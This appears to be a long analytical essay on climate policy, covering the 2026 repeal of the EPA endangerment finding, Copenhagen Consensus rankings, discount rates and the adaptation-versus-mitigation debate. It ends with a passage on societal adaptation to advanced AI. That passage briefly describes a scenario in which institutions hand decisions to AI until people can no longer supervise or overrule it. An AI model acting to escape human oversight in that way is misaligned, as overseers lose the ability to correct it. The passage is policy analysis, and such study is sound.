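The second Trump administration took up several of these arguments, but it relied less on adaptation than the think tanks had. In July 2025 Chris Wright's Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Wright had chosen McKitrick, the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, and the physicist Steven Koonin to write it. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming might do less economic harm than commonly believed and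 that aggressive emissions cuts might do more harm than good. They also said that the direct effect of American policy on the global climate would be too small to detect.

These authors disputed the mainstream estimates of harm that Goklany had argued from. More than 85 scientists replied in September with a review of over 400 pages, accusing them of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting research. The same month, the National Academies reported that the evidence of danger from greenhouse gases had grown stronger since 2009.

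### The endangerment finding

In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009, the EPA formally found that these gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate emissions from new vehicles. An administration that wanted to repeal those rules then had to challenge the finding or justify the repeal on other grounds.

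When the EPA judged in 2009 whether greenhouse gases were dangerous, it left out adaptation, which it treated as a possible response to the danger rather than evidence about whether the danger existed. This approach is sensible because otherwise an agency might call a pollutant safe just because people had bought filters to protect themselves from it.

In July 2025, the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding. According to Mondaq's *EPA proposes to rescind the 2009 greenhouse gas endangerment finding*, a legal summary, the agency argued that it had failed to consider adaptation, emissions cuts and costs when it made the finding, because it decided first that there was a danger and set standards only later. This was a fallback argument in case the courts held that the law allowed the EPA to regulate on climate grounds. The agency also claimed that it had "unreasonably analyzed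 the scientific record" in 2009 (EPA, 2025).

The EPA's final rule, issued on 12 February 2026, dropped the fallback argument. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency said that it lacked the legal authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change, and so could not settle the scientific disputes. It still objected to separating the finding from the standards, but now on the basis of what the statute allows. None of the main grounds in the EPA's summary depends on whether people can adapt. Pillion (2026) notes in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* that the agency had cited the Energy Department's report in the proposal. In the final rule, the agency said it was not relying on the report, partly because of concerns raised by commenters.

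The EPA's remaining practical argument was that the standards were futile. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by 0.037°C and sea-level rise by 1.4 centimetres by 2100. The agency compared that 0.037°C with a variation of 0.14°C in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025, but a temporary rise or fall doesn't cancel a lasting change. In 2009 the EPA had put these vehicles' share of world emissions at 4.3% and reasoned that every source had to contribute to reductions. If every source of that size were excused because its own cut would be futile, nobody would have to cut anything. Goklany's figures for Kyoto have a similar weakness, because they measure the small effect of one limited treaty and leave out what wider cuts could do.

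The final rule has critics on the free-market side too. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a lawyer who had drafted a brief for Cato called the repeal "a costly, symbolic gesture". He shared the EPA's view of what the Clean Air Act ought to mean, but wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected that view in 2007 and that only Congress could now change the law. Nilsen's *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (2026) reports that major oil industry groups had not fought for the repeal either. Experts told her that the companies feared a patchwork of state laws and a wave of lawsuits if federal regulation disappeared. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* points out that the repeal is also narrower than its name suggests, because it leaves in place the EPA's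 separate findings for aircraft engines and stationary sources such as power plants.

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, and a coalition including 24 states followed on 19 March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Both cases are before the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, 16 groups also asked the EPA to reconsider the rule, disputing its claim of futility.

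The court has moved slowly. On 22 April it set deadlines for preliminary motions, including one to suspend the repeal while the case continued, but declined to schedule arguments on whether the repeal was lawful. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, complained about this in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) and suspected the judges of waiting for a new president. By 15 August the court still had not scheduled the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a contrarian website.

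## The Copenhagen Consensus rankings

Four years before Goklany compared emissions cuts with bed nets, Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, asked a panel of prominent economists to make a similar comparison. Lomborg had become famous in 2001 with *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. He accepts that humans are warming the planet and mainly disputes what governments should spend on preventing it. His project, the Copenhagen Consensus, ranked ways of improving the world in 2004, 2008 and 2012, and ways of dealing with climate change in 2009. The panels put large emissions cuts at or near the bottom whenever they ranked them. But they never put adaptation at the top, and the responses to warming they ranked highest were mostly research.

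### How the panels worked

Each exercise began with an imaginary budget. Specialists wrote a paper on each problem, proposing several measures and estimating each one's benefit-cost ratio, which is the value of its benefits divided by its cost, both in today's money. A ratio of 5 means that each dollar spent brings $5 of benefits. Other specialists wrote critiques. A panel of five or eight economists then questioned the authors, and each member ranked the proposals. The median of these rankings decided the final order, so one member's high ranking could not raise a proposal far. For example, in 2012 the economist Finn Kydland ranked a plan for emptying latrines third, but it finished 21st.

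Many of the benefits were lives saved, so the 2012 authors had to put a price on them. They valued a year of healthy life at both $1,000 and $5,000, according to Lomborg's *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place* (2013). Lomborg argues that governments already price lives implicitly, for example when they set a speed limit.

The economists considered more than benefit-cost ratios when they ranked the proposals. In 2012 a tobacco tax had a ratio of 40 but came 22nd, because the panel thought it needed political will more than money. Research on geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) had an estimated ratio of about 1,000 and came 12th. A measure could also rank low and still be worth its cost. The Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively* points out that a fixed budget can run out before it reaches every project whose benefits exceed its costs.

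### Four rankings

| Year | Budget | Panel | First place | Carbon cuts | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 billion | 8 | Control of HIV/AIDS | 15th to 17th of 17 | No proposal |
| 2008 | $75 billion over four years | 8 | Micronutrients | At the bottom of 30 | Only in a package with emissions cuts and research, also at the bottom |
| 2009, climate only | $250 billion a year for ten years | 5 | Research on marine cloud whitening | Carbon taxes 12th to 15th of 15 | Planning for adaptation, 5th |
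| 2012 | $75 billion over four years | 5 | Nutrition for young children | Carbon tax not ranked | Not ranked |

All three climate proposals in 2004 were for cutting emissions, so that ranking can't show whether adaptation is better value. The proposals were prepared by William Cline, an economist who favoured stronger measures than the Kyoto Protocol. Cline (2004), in *Climate Change Assessment*, compared Kyoto with a worldwide "optimal" carbon tax and with a tax designed to limit the risk of very high damage. The optimal tax started at $170 a ton and peaked at $1,300 in 2200. According to Grist's *Bjorn Lomborg and climate change mitigation*, Cline put its cost at $128 trillion and its benefits at $271 trillion, a benefit-cost ratio of 2.1.

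The panel disagreed with Cline and judged that the costs of all three proposals would probably exceed their benefits. In its statement of the results, the panel objected to "too abrupt a shift toward lower emissions". It wanted more research into cheaper ways of cutting carbon. It was also interested in a tax that began much lower and rose gradually, but had not examined one closely enough to rank it.

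Some critics suspected that the organisers had picked a panel to get this result. The Economist, which co-sponsored the project, called this unfounded. Its correspondent had sat in on the private discussions and reported that none of the eight panellists dissented on climate. Still, the four rankings are not independent judgements, because Vernon Smith, Nancy Stokey and Thomas Schelling sat on all four panels. Schelling, who wrote the policy chapter of the 1983 report, did not oppose every emissions cut. In 2008 he said that tackling climate change would take measures such as carbon taxes, but that the best defence for developing countries would be "their own development".

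The 2009 panel came closest to comparing adaptation directly with emissions cuts. It ranked first research on marine cloud whitening, in which ships would spray seawater to make clouds reflect more sunlight. Energy research came second, research on reflective particles in the upper atmosphere third, and research on storing carbon fourth. Planning for adaptation, which the panel called unavoidable and wanted to benefit mainly developing countries, came fifth. Forest protection came eighth and methane cuts tenth. A $20 carbon tax in rich countries came 12th, ahead of worldwide taxes of $0.50, $3 and $68 per ton of carbon dioxide. Even so, the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate* includes the panel's view that a gradual, well-designed policy could cut emissions substantially at low cost.

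In 2012 the budget covered 16 of the 30 ranked proposals, most of them for health. Several proposals that the panel considered under headings other than climate change would help people live in a warmer climate. Research to raise crop yields ranked sixth, early warning of natural disasters seventh, and building flood walls 23rd. Raising houses above flood level ranked last. The panel did not rank adaptation or a carbon tax as separate items, but it called adaptation important and a tax of about $5 per ton of carbon dioxide, rising over time, "a sensible policy".

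The papers behind that ranking do not show that adaptation is better value than every emissions cut. One estimated that each dollar spent on adaptation would bring at least $1.65 of benefits. In another, the economist Richard Tol estimated that a tax of about $1.80 per ton of carbon would bring $1.50 to $9 of benefits per dollar of cost, and a tax of $250 only 2 to 12 cents. The papers used different models, so these estimates are only roughly comparable, but they support starting with small cuts much more clearly than adapting instead.

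### Lomborg's case for research

Lomborg starts from the fact that donors have limited money and attention. In 2012 the panel accepted an estimate that spending $300 million a year to make malaria drugs cheaper would prevent 300,000 child deaths. A donor who spends that money on something else should be able to explain why that is worth more. Lomborg thinks long lists of good causes, such as the UN's Millennium Development Goals, let governments avoid this comparison.

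His argument for energy research also deals with countries' reluctance to cut emissions before others do. Governments promise cuts and then miss their targets because making fossil fuel expensive is unpopular. But if research made clean energy cheaper than fossil fuel, people in China and India as well as Europe would buy it out of self-interest. Even a person who expects severe damage from warming might prefer research, because no policy that relies on lasting sacrifice seems likely to work.

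Gary Yohe, who led the 2008 climate paper, replied that research needs a policy that makes people use its results. Capturing carbon from a power station always costs more than releasing it, so if emitting is free, no company has a reason to install the equipment, however good it becomes. Yohe's group therefore expected the benefits of a research-only policy to fade.

The research plans that the panels liked also relied on a carbon tax. In 2008 Chris Green, an economist at McGill University, proposed an energy research programme funded by a carbon tax, and in 2009 he and Isabel Galiana proposed another. Their tax would start low, so that most countries might accept it, and rise steadily. They also warned against promising emissions cuts before the technology was ready. Their argument supports much of Lomborg's criticism of emissions targets, but it does not support funding research without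 a carbon price. A government that breaks its promises on emissions might also stop paying for research.

### What $1,000 in a hundred years is worth today

At a discount rate of r a year, damage of D in t years counts as D / (1 + r)^t today. One reason to discount is that money invested now can grow. At 5% a year, about $8 becomes $1,000 in a century, so an economist using that rate would pay only about $8 today to prevent $1,000 of damage then. Another reason is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them.

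| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 in 5 years | Value today of $1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $747 | $3 |
| 5% | $784 | $8 |
| 3% | $863 | $52 |
| 1.4% | $933 | $249 |

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 3% makes a benefit five years away 10% more valuable today, but a benefit a century away almost seven times as valuable. The choice of rate can therefore reverse a judgement on emissions cuts, whose benefits mostly come late, while barely affecting one on malaria treatment. In 2004 Cline proposed a rate of about 1.5%, while the panel preferred about 5%. Damage of $1,000 a century from now has a present value of $226 at Cline's rate, almost thirty times as much as at the panel's.

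Kåre Fog, a Danish biologist who runs a website on Lomborg's mistakes, found that the 2008 papers used different discount rates. The organisers had asked for results at 3% and 6%, and the final comparison used the 3% results for the health projects. Yohe's group used 5%, falling to 4% over a century, and Green used 4%. In Lomborg-errors' *Criticism of "Copenhagen Consensus 2008"*, Fog gives the benefit-cost ratio for Green's research plan as 16 at 4% and 28.5 at 3%. Malaria treatment had a ratio of 20 and heart disease treatment 25. Green's plan came 14th, just below the last project the budget could fund, and Fog called this cheating.

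Tol, one of Yohe's co-authors, said his group kept its own rate because it had fitted its models to that rate and would have had to recalibrate them extensively to use another. He thought the other authors, whose methods were simpler, should have switched to his group's rate. His explanation makes the mismatch look less like cheating, but the ratios still weren't comparable. At a common rate of 3%, Green's plan might well have moved up the one place it needed. Fog goes too far when he places the plan near the top, because the panel never ranked by ratio alone.

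The leading health projects do not depend on this choice. In 2012, even with very conservative assumptions, each dollar spent on better nutrition for young children brought at least $30 of benefits.

### The dispute with Yohe

Yohe had worked with William Nordhaus on the 1983 report. His group's paper, *Global Warming* (2008), favoured combining energy research, emissions cuts and adaptation aimed mainly at infectious disease, with a benefit-cost ratio of 2.7. Scoop's *The Copenhagen Consensus and Global Warming* reported that emissions cuts alone would cost $800 billion by 2100 but bring only $685 billion of benefits. The panel put all the paper's options at the bottom of its list and added Green's research plan in 14th place.

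That summer Lomborg cited the paper in the *Guardian* and wrote that warming would be a net benefit until about 2070, and that even moderate carbon cuts cost more than they were worth. Yohe (2008), in *Björn Lomborg has been a persistent global warming naysayer*, accused him of "a deliberate distortion of our conclusions". Yohe said the benefits went to rich countries, and only while warming stayed below about 2°C, whereas poor countries would lose immediately. He also said his group had never recommended research alone as a policy.

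Lomborg's claim about 2070 had some support. Fog, who is no ally of his, also read the paper as finding a net benefit for the world until about then, and attributed it largely to fewer winter deaths in rich countries. The paper valued each death according to the income of the country where it happened, so a death prevented in Denmark counted for more than one caused in Bangladesh. The worldwide total was therefore positive even though many of the poorest people lost, and Yohe was right that Lomborg's summary hid this.

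The claim about moderate cuts was weaker. The paper found that its emissions-only policy cost more than it gained, but Yohe and his co-authors blamed the policy's design, which assumed that only developed countries would limit emissions before 2100. Benefits rose well above costs when they moved most of the cuts to the second half of the century, allowed for uncertainty about future emissions, or had China and India join sooner. The result therefore doesn't show that moderate cuts in general are poor value.

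Ten days after Yohe's article, Lomborg and Yohe (2008) published a joint statement, *It's not about us*. They took back their recent comments about each other and called attributing motives "dangerous, distracting, and frequently wrong". They still disagreed about how much to rely on research, but agreed that adaptation, carbon cuts and research "in some combination are all necessary". Since Yohe withdrew the charge of deliberate distortion, his article is weak evidence of Lomborg's intent.

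### Why carbon taxes came last in 2009

In 2009, Lomborg's centre asked experts including the German energy economist Claudia Kemfert and the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. to propose and criticise policies. Kemfert and Pielke welcomed the effort to set priorities but objected to the result. They wrote that reflecting sunlight had a high estimated payoff, but so would any speculative research if one assumed that it might succeed. The panel's defence is that it recommended only research, partly to find out the technology's limits and risks. At about $1 billion, such research is cheap enough to be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed.

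Kemfert and Pielke also noticed that the panel had ranked energy research second but ignored the carbon tax in the proposal. They disagreed about how to price carbon but agreed that any serious policy had to do so. They also found it odd that adaptation came only fifth when the general rankings had put disease and malnutrition first. Healthier, better-fed people are less vulnerable to a changing climate. Counting nutrition as adaptation would move adaptation to the top of the general lists, but the term would then cover much of development aid.

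The damage estimate behind the taxes was very low, at $2 per extra ton of carbon. It came from Tol's model, but his survey of other studies in the same paper found median values of $14 or more. When Fog asked him about the difference, Tol confirmed that he had used the model's $2 and that the survey suggested a considerably higher figure, according to Lomborg-errors' *Criticism of "Copenhagen Consensus on Climate" 2009*.

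By 2012, when the panel called a low, rising carbon tax sensible, it was using a damage estimate of $19 per ton of carbon, or about $5 per ton of carbon dioxide. Four of its five members had also sat on the 2009 panel. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $5 of damage, two of the three worldwide taxes that came last in 2009 started too low rather than too high, though the $68 tax would still have been far above the damage. Changing one estimate was therefore enough to make a modest carbon tax look worthwhile, but not a steep one.

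### The budget

In his *Nature* article *Seeking a global solution*, the Columbia University economist Jeffrey Sachs criticised the first ranking. He wrote that the project had failed to connect scientists with policymakers, objected to a panel made up only of economists, and thought $50 billion far too little. Lomborg replied in the same journal that the world still had to set priorities, and that economists rather than natural scientists should do it. *$50 billion*, a defence of the project in Times Higher Education, said that perhaps the most common criticism was that the budget was too small.

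A larger budget doesn't by itself change the order of a list, but it funds more of the items. This would have mattered for energy research, which ranked just below the funding cutoff in both 2008 and 2012. The 2012 panel thought a green energy programme should begin at $1 billion a year, which would have fitted within a budget about 5% larger. Large emissions cuts ranked too low for a small increase to fund them. The budget also limited what the experts could propose. Yohe's group chose emissions targets that fitted within it, and Green pointed out in his paper, *Global Warming* (2008), that this made the group's results on emissions cuts harder to interpret.

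The climate physicist who writes as rasmus on the website RealClimate made a related complaint in *The Copenhagen Consensus* (2006), arguing that a five-year frame favours quick fixes over long-term problems. This is only partly right, because the time limit applied to the spending and not to the benefits, which Cline had counted as far ahead as 2300. The panel's discount rate did much more to reduce the weight of those later centuries.

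rasmus also doubted that societies have to choose between causes that different people can work on at the same time. Lomborg's own description of the budget gives this objection some force. He wrote that the 2012 exercise was about the roughly 1% of national income that rich countries spend on improving the world beyond their borders. A carbon tax doesn't draw on that money, and Tol noted in his paper for the 2012 exercise that climate policy is about raising money, not spending it. Like Goklany's figures, the lists can therefore guide a donor but can't settle whether power companies should pay for their emissions.

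### Lomborg's later position

In 2010 Lomborg called for a carbon tax and for spending $100 billion a year to fight climate change, mostly through clean technology. DeSmog's *Bjørn Lomborg*, a critical profile, covers his statements through 2023. In a 2020 journal article, he wrote that climate policies often cost far more than their benefits were worth and called the 2°C warming target unrealistic. He preferred a policy that would reduce warming from 4°C to 3.75°C. In 2023 he and the psychologist Jordan Peterson wrote that reaching net zero would cost far more than $100 trillion, for benefits "a fraction as large". He still wanted research to make clean energy cheap enough for everyone.

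Also in 2023, Lomborg told the Calgary Petroleum Club that media reports exaggerated the effects of warming and played down people's ability to adapt. He opposed carbon taxes on the grounds that states spend money less effectively than people do. His rankings do not support this view, since the 2012 panel endorsed a low carbon tax and made no such claim about government spending. A government can also return the revenue to taxpayers. If states do spend money badly, the public research programme he wants would have the same problem.

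### Who paid for the work

The Danish Environmental Assessment Institute, which Lomborg directed, set up the 2004 exercise with backing from *The Economist*. He founded the Copenhagen Consensus Center in 2006 and registered it as an American non-profit in 2008. DeSmog reports that it has raised more than $4 million since then, including at least $200,000 in 2013 from the charitable foundation of Paul Singer, a billionaire investor and Republican donor.

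Fog found no sign that the oil industry directly influenced Lomborg, although he thought that Lomborg always acted as if he wanted to help it. He did find that the three economists who wrote the adaptation paper for the 2009 exercise worked wholly or partly at the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei, an Italian research institute that the oil company Eni funds. Lomborg-errors nevertheless describes their analysis as less biased than many others. Fog objected mainly that they left out damage from weather disasters and counted mostly losses to farming and tourism. Farmers can switch crops as the climate shifts, but adapting to a sudden catastrophe is much harder, so the omission made adaptation look more effective and emissions cuts less valuable.

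## People who want both more adaptation and emissions cuts

Lomborg's rankings made emissions cuts, adaptation and research compete for one imaginary budget. Other writers have argued for more adaptation without smaller emissions cuts. Roger Pielke Jr., who criticised the 2009 ranking, had made their case in 2007 with Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz, in a *Nature* commentary subtitled "Lifting the taboo on adaptation".

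### The taboo

Pielke, Prins and colleagues complained in *Climate change 2007* (2007) that for much of two decades, people who wanted emissions cuts had treated adaptation as a subject to avoid. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, had called adaptation a "kind of laziness".

They argued that emissions cuts take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate, so people will face further warming whatever governments do. Goklany used the same delay to argue against cuts. The delay is a reason to protect people in the meantime, but it doesn't justify postponing the cuts.

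People are also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as population growth on exposed coasts. Scientists had known for decades that a storm like Hurricane Katrina would one day strike New Orleans, yet after Katrina hit in 2005, the debate turned to whether warming had played a part. Poor countries had already called on the UN climate talks to pay more attention to adaptation in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

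The commentary's most original complaint is that the UN climate convention counts as adaptation only what people do in response to changes that greenhouse gases cause. If a city builds a flood wall, only the extra height that warming makes necessary counts, and the rest is ordinary development. Pielke and colleagues thought this definition led to bizarre results in places such as the Philippines, where policymakers had begun to worry about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year. Groundwater pumping was making the land there sink at least ten times as fast, by several centimetres a year and in places by more than a decimetre.

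Pielke and colleagues took another example from one of Goklany's papers, which projected that the number of people at risk from malaria would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would raise the risk by at most 7%. Goklany used such figures to argue that emissions cuts were poor value for money, but Pielke and colleagues argued only that malaria was a poor reason for cutting emissions, which doesn't weaken the other reasons. They called for institutions and investment for adaptation "at least equal" to those that governments had built around the UN convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

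That request fits badly with their premise that political attention is limited and that an "obsession" with cutting emissions distracts people from the main causes of flooding. If attention is fixed, a minister who gives more of it to groundwater has less left for power stations. The problem is smaller where different people do the two jobs, such as when a water board controls the wells and an energy ministry licenses the power stations.

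Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, criticized the "insidious" assumption that supporting adaptation must mean losing support for emissions cuts. Gore came to agree. "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention," he told *The Economist*, as quoted in Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. Gore said he had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Some campaigners now expect talk of adaptation to win support for climate policy. Read (2025), in *Why We Need to Talk About Adaptation*, wants it to be "what people first think about when they think about climate". These expectations are guesses about how the public will react, and even well-meant talk of adaptation could delay cuts.

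### What vulnerable countries ask for

The governments most exposed to warming ask for both adaptation money and faster emissions cuts, and they think the money is of little use without the cuts. *Submission on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States* (2026), a paper for the 2026 UN climate conference, says that without deep global cuts, the 39 member countries' own efforts to adapt "will be overwhelmed".

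If sea walls work only when emissions are cut, building them makes the cuts more valuable. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) distinguishes hard limits to adaptation, beyond which no protection works, from soft limits, which more money could shift. It says slow progress on emissions is already pushing islands towards the hard limits, while a shortage of grants makes the soft ones worse. It expects private investors to supply only about 10% of the adaptation money that islands need.

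Tuvalu stands barely two metres above the sea. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, its prime minister, Feleti Teo, said the country was creating higher land and strengthening its coastal defences, but that adaptation alone would not protect it. "The world must cut emissions, phase out fossil fuels," he said, according to News' *Pacific island nations warn of rising seas, demand more climate financing* (2026). Niue's prime minister asked for three times as much adaptation finance, in grants and not loans. A year earlier, at COP30 in Brazil, the Maldives called for adaptation to be a global priority equal to mitigation, the Maldives President's Office reported. Pielke and colleagues had wanted something close to this in 2007.

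The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2026 that developing countries would need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. Governments at COP30 had called for adaptation finance to triple by then, but Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that even this would cover only 20 to 29% of the need. Governments also have not agreed on the figure to triple. The target would be $60 billion if they started from $20 billion, or $120 billion if they started from $40 billion. At COP31 in Antalya, they left a proposed target of $120 billion undecided, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

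The conference ended without its main political agreement. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which did not mention fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) lists the Marshall Islands among the objectors. Writing for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the collapse in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, and report that many other developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on adaptation money. The EU insisted that the text mention fossil fuels, but Global Voices' *COP 31 was a flop* (2026) notes that the EU's climate commissioner had reportedly called talks on new climate finance "dead in the water" before negotiations began.

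The draft offered little on either emissions cuts or money, so the countries that refused it were not choosing one over the other. But governments that want both can evidently disagree about what to accept when they can't get everything they want.

### Gates's memo

About two weeks before COP30, Bill Gates addressed a memo, *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), to its attendees. Gates co-founded Microsoft, and his foundation pays for health and farming programmes in poor countries. He also founded Breakthrough Energy, which has backed more than 150 clean-energy companies. The memo rejected the "doomsday view" that warming will soon wreck civilisation. Gates expected the world to be 2 to 3°C warmer by 2100 than in 1850 if governments took only moderate action, and thought people could still "live and thrive in most places on Earth". He wrote that the doomsday view made climate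 campaigners "focus too much on near-term emissions goals" and drew money away from better uses.

He asked for two changes. First, governments and companies should reduce the "Green Premium", the extra cost of doing something without emissions, to zero, and each climate conference should hear reports on progress in electricity, manufacturing, farming, transport and buildings. Second, people should judge every climate project by how many lives it saved or improved for its cost. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, had spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, a little over $1,000 for each life. But rich countries were cutting aid, and Gavi would have 25% less money over the next five years than over the past five.

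Gates relied partly on a study by the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab. Projected deaths from climate change fell by more than half when the researchers accounted for expected economic growth in poor countries. Gates inferred that faster growth would save more people, and concluded that "development is adaptation". His inference holds only if the extra growth causes little extra warming, so his argument depends on clean technology as well as growth.

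He still supported cutting emissions. "Every tenth of a degree of heating that we prevent is hugely beneficial," he wrote, and he said he was putting more of his own money into clean technology. He also predicted that some readers would see the memo as "a sneaky way of arguing that we shouldn't take climate change seriously".

Gates's argument, like Goklany's figures and Lomborg's lists, can guide an aid budget, but the near-term emissions goals he criticised apply mostly to power stations, cars and factories. He pointed out that the International Energy Agency had cut its forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 from 50 billion tons to 30 billion within a decade, and credited cheaper clean technology. Subsidies and emissions targets helped create the market in which that technology became cheap, so the lower forecast is weak evidence against such targets. Gates asked policymakers to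 protect funding for clean technology but did not propose a carbon price, so Yohe's objection to a research-only policy applies to his argument too.

Gates told reporters that if he had to choose, he would accept another tenth of a degree of warming to get rid of malaria, according to SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025). Most people would probably make the same choice, but no government faces it. A year later the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, told the leaders at Antalya that a tenth of a degree "is a coral reef. It's a harvest, it's a village", according to the Los Angeles Times' *World leaders urge stronger and faster action at U.N. climate talks* (2026). AOSIS expects about 2.7°C of warming on the present course, well inside the range that Gates thought most places could live with. He may be right about most places even if atolls could not live with that much warming.

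Critics mainly objected to presenting emissions cuts and human welfare as a choice. The Princeton climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer called this a false choice and expected opponents of climate policy to misuse Gates's words. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner argued that ending the world's reliance on oil, coal and gas was itself the best way to make people prosperous. A commentary in Worth agreed with Gates about putting human well-being first but objected to a debate about "merely dividing what little already exists". Gates could reply to the commentary that aid budgets were shrinking, and that whoever spends them has to set priorities until they grow.

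### How "also" turns into "instead"

A reader can accept everything in the 2007 commentary and still want to close coal plants immediately. Arguing for adaptation instead of emissions cuts also requires the premise that cuts aren't worth their cost once people have adapted. Neither Pielke and colleagues nor Gates asserts this. But they agree with people who do on many other points, such as that some warming is coming anyway, that poverty and disease kill more people than warming does, and that societies can protect themselves. Someone arguing against cuts can quote them on these points and leave out what they say about cuts.

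This happened to the 2007 commentary within months. In *Climate Change*, Peter (2007) reposted the whole text on his blog and told readers it meant "We can not stop or alter climate change". The commentary instead says that cuts take decades to work. Sarewitz's university had already blurred the point in its press release, ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, by saying that adaptation "would go further" than "just cutting gas emissions". This could mean either that adding adaptation to cuts is better than cuts alone or that adaptation is better than cuts.

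Sarewitz was partly to blame for being misread. Mongabay's *Societies must adapt to global warming, mitigation alone is not the answer* (2007) quotes him complaining that the "obsession" with human effects on the climate had hidden "the more important problems" of building resilient societies. Readers easily take this to mean that human effects on the climate should go unaddressed, though he didn't say so.

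Supporters of emissions cuts can make the same mistake. Later in 2007 Prins and Rayner wrote that mitigation and adaptation "must go hand in hand". The Inkstain blog post *Adaptation and Mitigation* (2007) accused the economist John Quiggin of treating them as opponents of mitigation anyway. Quiggin replied that the blogger, following Pielke, was the one forcing the debate onto a single scale with adaptation at one end and mitigation at the other.

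Gates's memo had a much larger audience. Pielke welcomed it the next day as "climate realism" in *Bill Gates Shakes Up the Climate Discussion*. The geographer Mike Hulme, who has long argued against treating climate change as an emergency, wrote in Hulme (2025), *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, that he fully agreed with it, and then restated it in what he openly said were his own words. He summarised one of Gates's points as saying that temperature is not the best measure of progress on climate, but his restatement called trying to control global temperature "a poor policy target". Someone can accept the first claim and still want to limit warming. A reader who knew only Hulme's version wouldn't guess that Gates thought every tenth of a degree worth preventing.

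President Trump went much further, declaring on social media that he had won the war on the climate change "hoax" and that Gates had finally admitted to being completely wrong. Gates answered that this was a gigantic misreading of the memo. He was right about the text, which called climate change "a very important problem" that the world needed to solve. But that sentence came after several paragraphs on what the climate movement was getting wrong, so Trump could find support in the memo without reading that far. The islands' case for adaptation is harder to misuse as an argument against emissions cuts, because AOSIS wrote that adaptation will fail unless those cuts are deep.

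## The case for adapting society to advanced AI

AI policy researchers have taken the distinction between mitigation and adaptation directly from climate policy. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) compare restrictions on AI systems with emissions cuts, because both tackle a danger at its source. Like Pielke and the island states, they want adaptation alongside such measures, calling it a "crucial complement". Other writers would rather strengthen society's defences than limit who has the technology.

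### From a model to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Measures at the first two steps are capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptation covers the other three steps and leaves the capabilities and their spread unchanged, much as a sea wall protects a coast without reducing warming.

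The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends people individually tailored messages to trick them into giving access to a computer system. The table shows this example at each step of the chain, though the measures in the first two rows are the paper's general examples.

| Step | The example | A measure that acts just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
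| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Widen access in stages, and cut off customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal has the model write messages to a company's staff | Avoidance: make staff contact details harder to find, or threaten punishment |
| Initial harm | A message works, and the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files | Defence: train staff to spot such messages, and let very few people open sensitive files |
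| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones |

Laws that punish harmful uses count as avoidance, so use-based regulation is a form of adaptation. In this example, the arms manufacturer and the government do most of the adapting, and the company that built the model does none.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until people can no longer supervise those decisions. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes work, require human approval of important decisions, or remove a harmful AI system from its decision-making role. The last measure works only if the government can still overrule the system, and people would be losing that ability in this scenario. Bernardi and colleagues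 offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that they would work.

### Why restrictions may not hold

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on capability-modifying interventions alone. One is that training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to ever smaller firms, and perhaps eventually to individuals.

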